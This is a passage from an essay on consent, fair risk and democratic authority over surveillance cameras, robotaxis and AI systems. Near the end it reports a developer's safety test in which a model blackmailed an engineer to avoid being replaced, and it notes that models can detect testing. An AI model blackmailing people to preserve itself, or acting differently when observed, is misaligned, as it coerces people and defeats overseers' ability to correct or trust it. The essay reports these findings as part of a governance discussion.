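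Politics probably mattered at least as much as procedure. The ordinance and the right to cancel already existed in June, when the council voted the other way. Since then, the ACLU's local foundation had sued the city, opposition to Flock had grown across the country, and two councillors had publicly changed their minds.

### What councils learned after approving the cameras

Flock's system can let other agencies search a city's scans, but many councils believed they were approving a local tool controlled by local police. Lilly Irani, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a member of the coalition against the cameras, called the system "a national data-sharing network" and said people had grown alarmed as they came to understand this.

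In Mountain View, California, an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge. Officials then voted to end the contract. Even an honest police chief could not have warned the council, because the department did not know. The opacity came from not knowing who was using the results and had little to do with complicated algorithms, since reading a number plate is easy to explain. As with the Havasupai council's approval of diabetes research, permission for a local camera system does not cover a use that nobody described.

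The City of Berkeley (2026) listed nine cities and towns that had cancelled contracts with Flock in 2025 and early 2026, including Austin, Flagstaff and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Such lists make withdrawal look more complete than it was. This one includes Denver, where the council rejected a longer contract but the mayor kept the cameras running under a free extension that needed no vote.

Belmore (2026) reported in *City Council to take up surveillance technology resolution Nov. 24* that Alexandria, Virginia, still had its disconnected cameras on their poles. San Diego's cameras, by contrast, are due to come down by 1 February, according to Ludy (2026) in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

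| City | Decision | What happened to the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Evanston, Illinois | Ended its Flock contract in 2025 | Flock took most of them down, then put them back up without the city's permission |
| Alexandria, Virginia | Switched off its Flock cameras | Still mounted in November 2026, and due to come down by the end of December |
| San Diego | Ended its use of plate readers in November 2026 | Disconnected within a week, and due to come down by 1 February 2027 |
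| Fresno, California | Is letting its Flock contract expire in February 2027 | Another company's cameras will replace them |

A camera left on its pole may be harmless if nobody can use it, but passing drivers can't tell whether it has been disabled. San Diego handled this better than most cities. By noon the day after the vote, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down, and Flock confirmed within the week that it had disconnected its services.

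Withdrawing permission for cameras protects drivers from future scans but does much less about the scans already collected. San Diego will delete the scans that nobody had downloaded and keep those that the police had already saved as evidence, which seems fair to people awaiting trial. But a city cannot delete copies that another agency has made. Privacy advocates had warned Oakland that once scans end up in a federal database, the local police lose control of them.

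Fresno's council changed its supplier of plate readers but kept using the technology. Residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and raised the same objections to its replacement, Axon. Morano (2026) reports in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* that on 3 December 2026 the council unanimously approved a five-year agreement with Axon, worth about $26.6 million, which includes 88 plate readers. Councillor Mike Karbassi said the police had long relied on plate readers to investigate violence and other offences, and he did not want the possible consequences of removing them on his conscience.

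Two Fresno councillors are revising the rules for the cameras after a town hall and private meetings with a group of residents, and the council must vote on those rules before anyone switches the cameras on. Oakland's ordinance requires a use policy before the purchase. Fresno's councillors will debate theirs after committing the city to the contract, when it will be much harder to decide that no policy would be good enough.

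## Standards other than consent: fair risk, public reasons and collective decisions

San Diego and Fresno decided about plate readers without asking each driver, and no city could have done otherwise. If people needed permission for every risk they impose on others, cities would have to remove street cameras, but people would also have to give up most ordinary activities. Driving to work, for example, slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and drivers do it without asking pedestrians for permission.

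In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing a slight probability of a harm that would violate someone's rights also violates those rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that if it always does, the right not to be killed would forbid driving through any town where other people live. But defenders of rights can't easily exempt small probabilities, because they count even small harms, such as the theft of a pin, as violations.

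Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would create "a society of stalemates", because each resident could veto every driver and each driver could veto a neighbour's coal fire.

### Risk within a fair system

Risk analysts usually avoid the stalemate by adding up everyone's expected gains and losses. Hansson objects that this ignores who bears them. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10, but the manager would not be irrational to refuse to put one man at such high risk.

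Hansson starts instead from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when that right gives way. He tries five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. Someone may be exposed to a risk only if:

1. A greater benefit outweighs it. This lets one person carry a risk so that somebody else can gain.
2. A greater benefit *to that person* outweighs it. This would stop all traffic, because most car journeys do nothing for the people they endanger.
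3. She benefits directly, or several people run the same risk under a system that benefits her overall. Drivers can now endanger one another, but people can trade only like for like.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while using goods from another factory that endangers someone else.
5. That system is also equitable. Without this condition, a lower class could do all the dangerous work and end up barely better off than if it had no society at all.

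The fifth rule is his preliminary proposal. It suits opaque systems because whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing each person to it, so a deployer's ignorance counts against the deployer. The housing office cannot show that its model works to the advantage of tenants paid in cash if it has never checked how the model scores them. Even if the model reduced mistakes overall, those tenants could complain that they bore most of the remaining mistakes and got nothing in return.

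The rule does not specify what an arrangement should be compared with or who decides what counts as equitable. Almost any arrangement is better than living outside society, but the natural comparison for a new AI system is with whatever it replaces. Amsterdam's staff found several reasonable definitions of fairness that no model could satisfy at once, and philosophical argument did not settle which one to use.

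### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Hansson gives road traffic as an example of a fair exchange of risks, since two drivers endanger each other and both gain from being allowed to drive. A robotaxi company endangers other road users but can't be physically injured itself, so to make the exchange fair, its cars need to make the streets safer or more useful for the people outside them.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services across the state, let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The commission voted 3–1 after six and a half hours of public comment, Mission Local (2023) reported. Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023) describes vigorous pushback from the city's transport and safety agencies and many residents. The agencies called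 the approval premature and said it did not properly consider safety and emergency crews, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CPUC approves full use of driverless robocabs in San Francisco*. Transport authorities in Los Angeles filed similar concerns.

The vote decided less than the reaction suggests, because both companies could already run free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). If the vote had failed, the cars would have stayed on the streets, though probably fewer of them, since the companies could have earned much less.

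The commission could not have shown that the cars worked to a pedestrian's advantage. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted yes and had previously been a lawyer at Cruise, admitted in a press release from CPUC (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers. The approval can still be defended, because nobody can collect such data without driving the cars. But this makes the service an experiment, so the public needs the protections of an experiment, including honest reports of what goes wrong.

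Within two months, Cruise failed to report a crash honestly to regulators. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. At a meeting the next day, Cruise employees played a video of the crash for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but did not mention the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting.

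The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The suspension shows the value of an agency that can stop a deployment, but the DMV could not act on the dragging until someone reported it.

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If that is even roughly right, pedestrians benefit from robotaxis even if they never ride in one, and Waymo now comes much closer to meeting Hansson's standard than either company did in 2023. But crash rates leave out the harm a stalled car does when it blocks an ambulance from reaching a patient, who may be streets away.

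Cities now complain most about that burden. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power outages had brought the cars under public scrutiny. A federal lawmaker has proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). As of August 2026, California law did not require companies to send someone to help when a car caused an obstruction, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* by Conklin (2026), who lobbies for the state's cities.

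A new state law, SB 1246, gives localities some power to punish. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that from 2028 it will require stronger support from operators and allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A car that blocks a fire engine for 25 minutes will not trigger the penalty. An earlier version of the bill would also have guaranteed crews a company contact on site within 10 minutes, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office, in *No Driver, No Oversight?*

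California cities still can't refuse robotaxis. In August 2026, Waymo won approval to expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*). San Diego's council could only ask for more safeguards, which it did the following month (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November, the same council was able to shut down the city's license plate readers with a single vote. That week, local transport officials were still asking for more control over robotaxis, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station and a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

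### Reasons people can understand and contest

Several philosophers hold that people should be able to judge for themselves whether a system treats them fairly, which they can do only if they get reasons they understand.

Seth Lazar argues that AI systems already govern people by shaping what they can know, what they can have and which options they have open. He says whoever holds this power must use it in a way that lets reasonable members of the community work out whether it is legitimate. On this view, a deployer owes an explanation to the public as well as to the person it turned down. For example, a rejected rental applicant can't tell from her rejection letter that the model gives lower scores to everyone who earns cash wages.

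Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the individual's need to be able to stand up for her own interests. Before a decision, she has to know the rules so that she can plan. Afterwards, she has to know how the decision-maker applied them to spot mistakes. For example, a tenant who learns that a model counts late rent can ask her landlord to correct a wrong entry.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply a similar test to public authorities. An official decision should connect the facts of a case and the relevant rules to the outcome in a way that people can follow. A model that has learned its own patterns from old case files may predict well without making that connection.

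Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on this work to argue that opacity is "a legitimacy defect" rather than an engineering quirk, because people who cannot see why a system acted will regard even its correct decisions as arbitrary. Where explaining every output is impossible, he suggests that a deployer could instead publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters in plain language about serious decisions, and offer people a review that gives them a proper answer.

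The housing office could do all of this. In its letter, it might tell the tenant that the model ranked her below the cut-off, list the facts that usually matter most, and give her two weeks to correct them or ask a caseworker to read her file. It could also say how often caseworkers had changed the result for other people. She would then know what to do next, even without knowing how the model reached her score.

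Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people widely believe someone holds power rightfully. People can be wrong about this, as some participants in the MIT voting experiment were. He cites a study in China in which the outward forms of legality made respondents regard policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. He warns against "legitimacy-washing", but Lazar's requirement is stricter because people must be able to discover that their government or employer is using a system without the right to do so.

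### Are human officials any less opaque?

A caseworker's reasoning can't be inspected directly either. John Zerilli and colleagues ask in a 2019 paper whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard, since human decisions also have serious transparency problems. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

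This is a good reply to anyone who demands to know exactly how a model works. It is weaker against Vredenburgh or Beckman and colleagues, who want something that human officials can supply. If a caseworker writes that a tenant earns too much, the tenant can disprove it with a payslip, whatever the caseworker's actual reason was, but a score of 41 gives the tenant nothing to disprove. Caseworkers also differ, so an applicant misjudged by one may do better with another, while a model repeats its mistake for every similar applicant.

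A model is sometimes easier to examine than a caseworker, because an auditor can test it on thousands of cases overnight. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that people overstate technical opacity, because a deployer can disclose a lot about a model that nobody can interpret, including what data it was trained on and how often it errs. They worry more about deliberate secrecy, which deployers defend by saying that openness would help applicants cheat or competitors copy the model. These claims can also hide bad design.

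Their remedy is to start with error rates, which a deployer can publish without either danger. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, the law should require the deployer to disclose more unless it can justify staying silent. This helps with failures that nobody has named, but only for groups that someone thought to compare. Amsterdam, for instance, never compared parents with other applicants.

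### What a vote can authorise

Two people can understand a system equally well and still disagree about whether to use it. Democratic authorisation settles their disagreement without either of them changing their mind. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that when people must live under a common rule but disagree about what it should be, giving each an equal say treats them publicly as equals. Someone who ignores the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's. Those who lose therefore have a reason to accept the decision even though they have not consented to it.

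This also explains why a company cannot acquire the same authority by behaving fairly. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can improve how Meta moderates speech, but it cannot justify Meta having that power. Abiri proposes that legislatures, regulators or other recognised public bodies adopt the rules for important AI systems, publish their reasons and provide a way to amend the rules.

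Voting has limits, some of which Christiano himself accepts. A majority has no authority to strip people of basic rights or of their equal say. A minority that loses every vote also has a real complaint, because its formal equality never gets it the outcome it voted for. Representatives can authorise only what they know about, as several American councils found after approving police cameras.

Robotaxis show a further limit, which is that voters' influence can become very weak as authority passes from one body to another. California's voters elect a governor, the governor appoints the utilities commissioners, and in 2023 the commissioners checked two companies' applications against requirements the commission had adopted in 2020. Each step was lawful, but a San Franciscan who disliked the outcome would have struggled to find an election in which robotaxis had been an issue.

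This does not mean the city should have had a veto. A blind commuter from Oakland might badly want a driverless taxi but has no vote in San Francisco. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should take part, the electorate would include practically everyone in the world.

### Proposals for deciding together

Some researchers would keep consent but let groups exercise it. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" for decisions about data. Organisers would pick members at random, usually so that the panel resembled the population in traits such as gender, income and education. Members would hear from different sides, discuss, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. The researchers imagine one assembly that replaces the consent notices on websites and another that decides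 about training generative AI. The proposal is a design that has not yet been tested in experiments.

An assembly deals well with lack of expertise, since its members have time to learn what a passer-by could not learn from a sign. It does little to include small groups. If applicants for rent aid make up 1 per cent of a city, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a purely random panel of 100 people will include none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for a group they know about, but not for people whom a model disadvantages without anyone noticing.

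Existing citizens' assemblies mostly advise governments. Ireland's recommended in 2017 that the country relax its abortion law, but the law changed only after parliament called a referendum and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens spent months on climate policy, at a cost of more than €5 million. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some and the government weakened others. An assembly on AI could bind a deployer if a law made its decisions binding, but its members would then be refusing on behalf of people who never chose them, much as Amsterdam's Participation Council would have done if it had held a veto.

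Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that everyone affected by AI has a right to help govern it, and they compare AI to infrastructure such as schools and utilities. This "Right to AI" would let people shape a system's aims, data and acceptable risks, which goes well beyond a right to an explanation. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which runs from manipulation to citizen control, into four tiers. In the lowest tier, people are merely consumers who may fill in a survey. To put the right into practice, they suggest local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together.

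A power to set acceptable risks has to include a power to refuse, because without one a council is only being consulted. Governing a system would also take a lot of time, since the council has to keep meeting for as long as anyone uses it. Oakland's nine volunteers could barely keep up with one police department. People with two jobs and small children would find it hardest to serve, and they are among those a benefits model is most likely to score.

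The law has moved in this direction more cautiously. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) describes a growing number of American and European rules that bring affected groups into decisions about data and AI. The EU's data protection law, for instance, requires organisations to seek people's views on risky uses of data "where appropriate". Under a 2024 draft of California's rules, a risk assessment "may involve" consumers or groups that represent them, so a business could leave them out.

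Kaminski and Malgieri trace this softness to an unlikely alliance between campaigners for racial justice, who want communities to have power over systems that harm them, and companies and regulators, who see participation as a way to manage risk. The resulting rules help deployers improve a system but rarely let anyone reject it. Kaminski and Malgieri want firmer duties, along with money and expert help for the groups involved. They also want a group right that would let people challenge an AI system together after it was in use. A successful challenge could change the system's design or end its use.

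| Proposal | Who decides | Whether a no binds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent assemblies (Kyi and colleagues) | A randomly chosen panel | Only if a law says so | Organisers, experts and months of members' time |
| Right to AI (Mushkani and colleagues) | Affected people, through bodies such as local AI councils | It would have to, for the right to mean anything | Permanent institutions, and people with time to run them |
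| Participation under current law (Kaminski and Malgieri) | The deployer | Rarely | Meetings and paperwork |
| Group right to contest (Kaminski and Malgieri) | Whoever hears the challenge, such as a court or regulator | Yes, if the challenge succeeds | Lawyers, experts and delay |

The right to contest looks the most practical for the housing office. Applicants don't have to agree in advance or staff a permanent council, and a tenants' union could bring a case once it saw a pattern that no single tenant could prove. Its weakness is that people have to suffer the harm before they can challenge it.

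### What the EU AI Act makes deployers say

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains some of the most detailed duties to inform people. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits. These duties have some exceptions, including for criminal investigations.

The rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits, go further. Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission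 proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 as part of its "digital omnibus" package, and the European Parliament and national governments both backed that date in 2026.

The Act distinguishes between informing people and asking for their consent. When a developer tests a high-risk system on people in real conditions before selling it, the Act generally requires their informed consent and lets them withdraw at any time. A tenant in Lyon could therefore refuse to be a test subject. Once the city had bought the finished system, she would have a right to be told about it and to ask for an explanation, but no right to refuse.

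### When everyone is affected

People who live beside a planned data centre can at least identify themselves as an affected group. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), recommends that they negotiate community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts about matters such as local jobs and environmental protection. These agreements work best where residents already have some bargaining power.

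A general-purpose model has no neighbours in this sense, because the same model may draft a landlord's letters, screen job applicants in another country and help a student cheat. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) report interviews with 12 people indirectly tied to AI, such as data workers and activists, and ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is public-facing. If so, no assembly or union can speak for the affected community. The developer also cannot tell people what they would be agreeing to, because other companies will decide how to use the model.

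Developers instead publish safety reports, which can be very frank. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test with a fictional scenario, in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. Few outsiders could have discovered this behaviour before the model's release. Once it was published, other researchers were able to look for it in other companies' models.

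Like pollution registers, the reports mainly help people who can act on them. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish such reports when they release new frontier models, so these companies can no longer skip a report to save time. But the developer still chooses most of the tests. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Testing a model alone also cannot show how a landlord's screening tool built on it will treat applicants with foreign names. Reports usually come out on the day of the release, after the company has decided to release the model.

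In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement that would reverse that order. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with politicians and celebrities with very different views.

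Today a developer may go ahead unless somebody stops it. Under the statement, it would have to wait until the public agreed, which is closer to asking permission than anything else in the governance of general-purpose models. However, the statement does not explain what would count as buy-in. The institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or never be built, but Americans can't answer for Nigerians or Indonesians. No world electorate exists to hold a vote, and requiring every country to agree would bring back the stalemate, harming people who might have lived longer because of such AI's discoveries.

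Even overwhelming support would not show that the risk was fair to those who opposed it. The scientific condition matters more for them, since an AI system that nobody could control would endanger opponents as much as supporters. San Diego disconnected its license plate readers within a week of changing its mind, but many of the signatories fear that nobody could disconnect a superintelligence, which is why they want the public's answer before anyone builds one.
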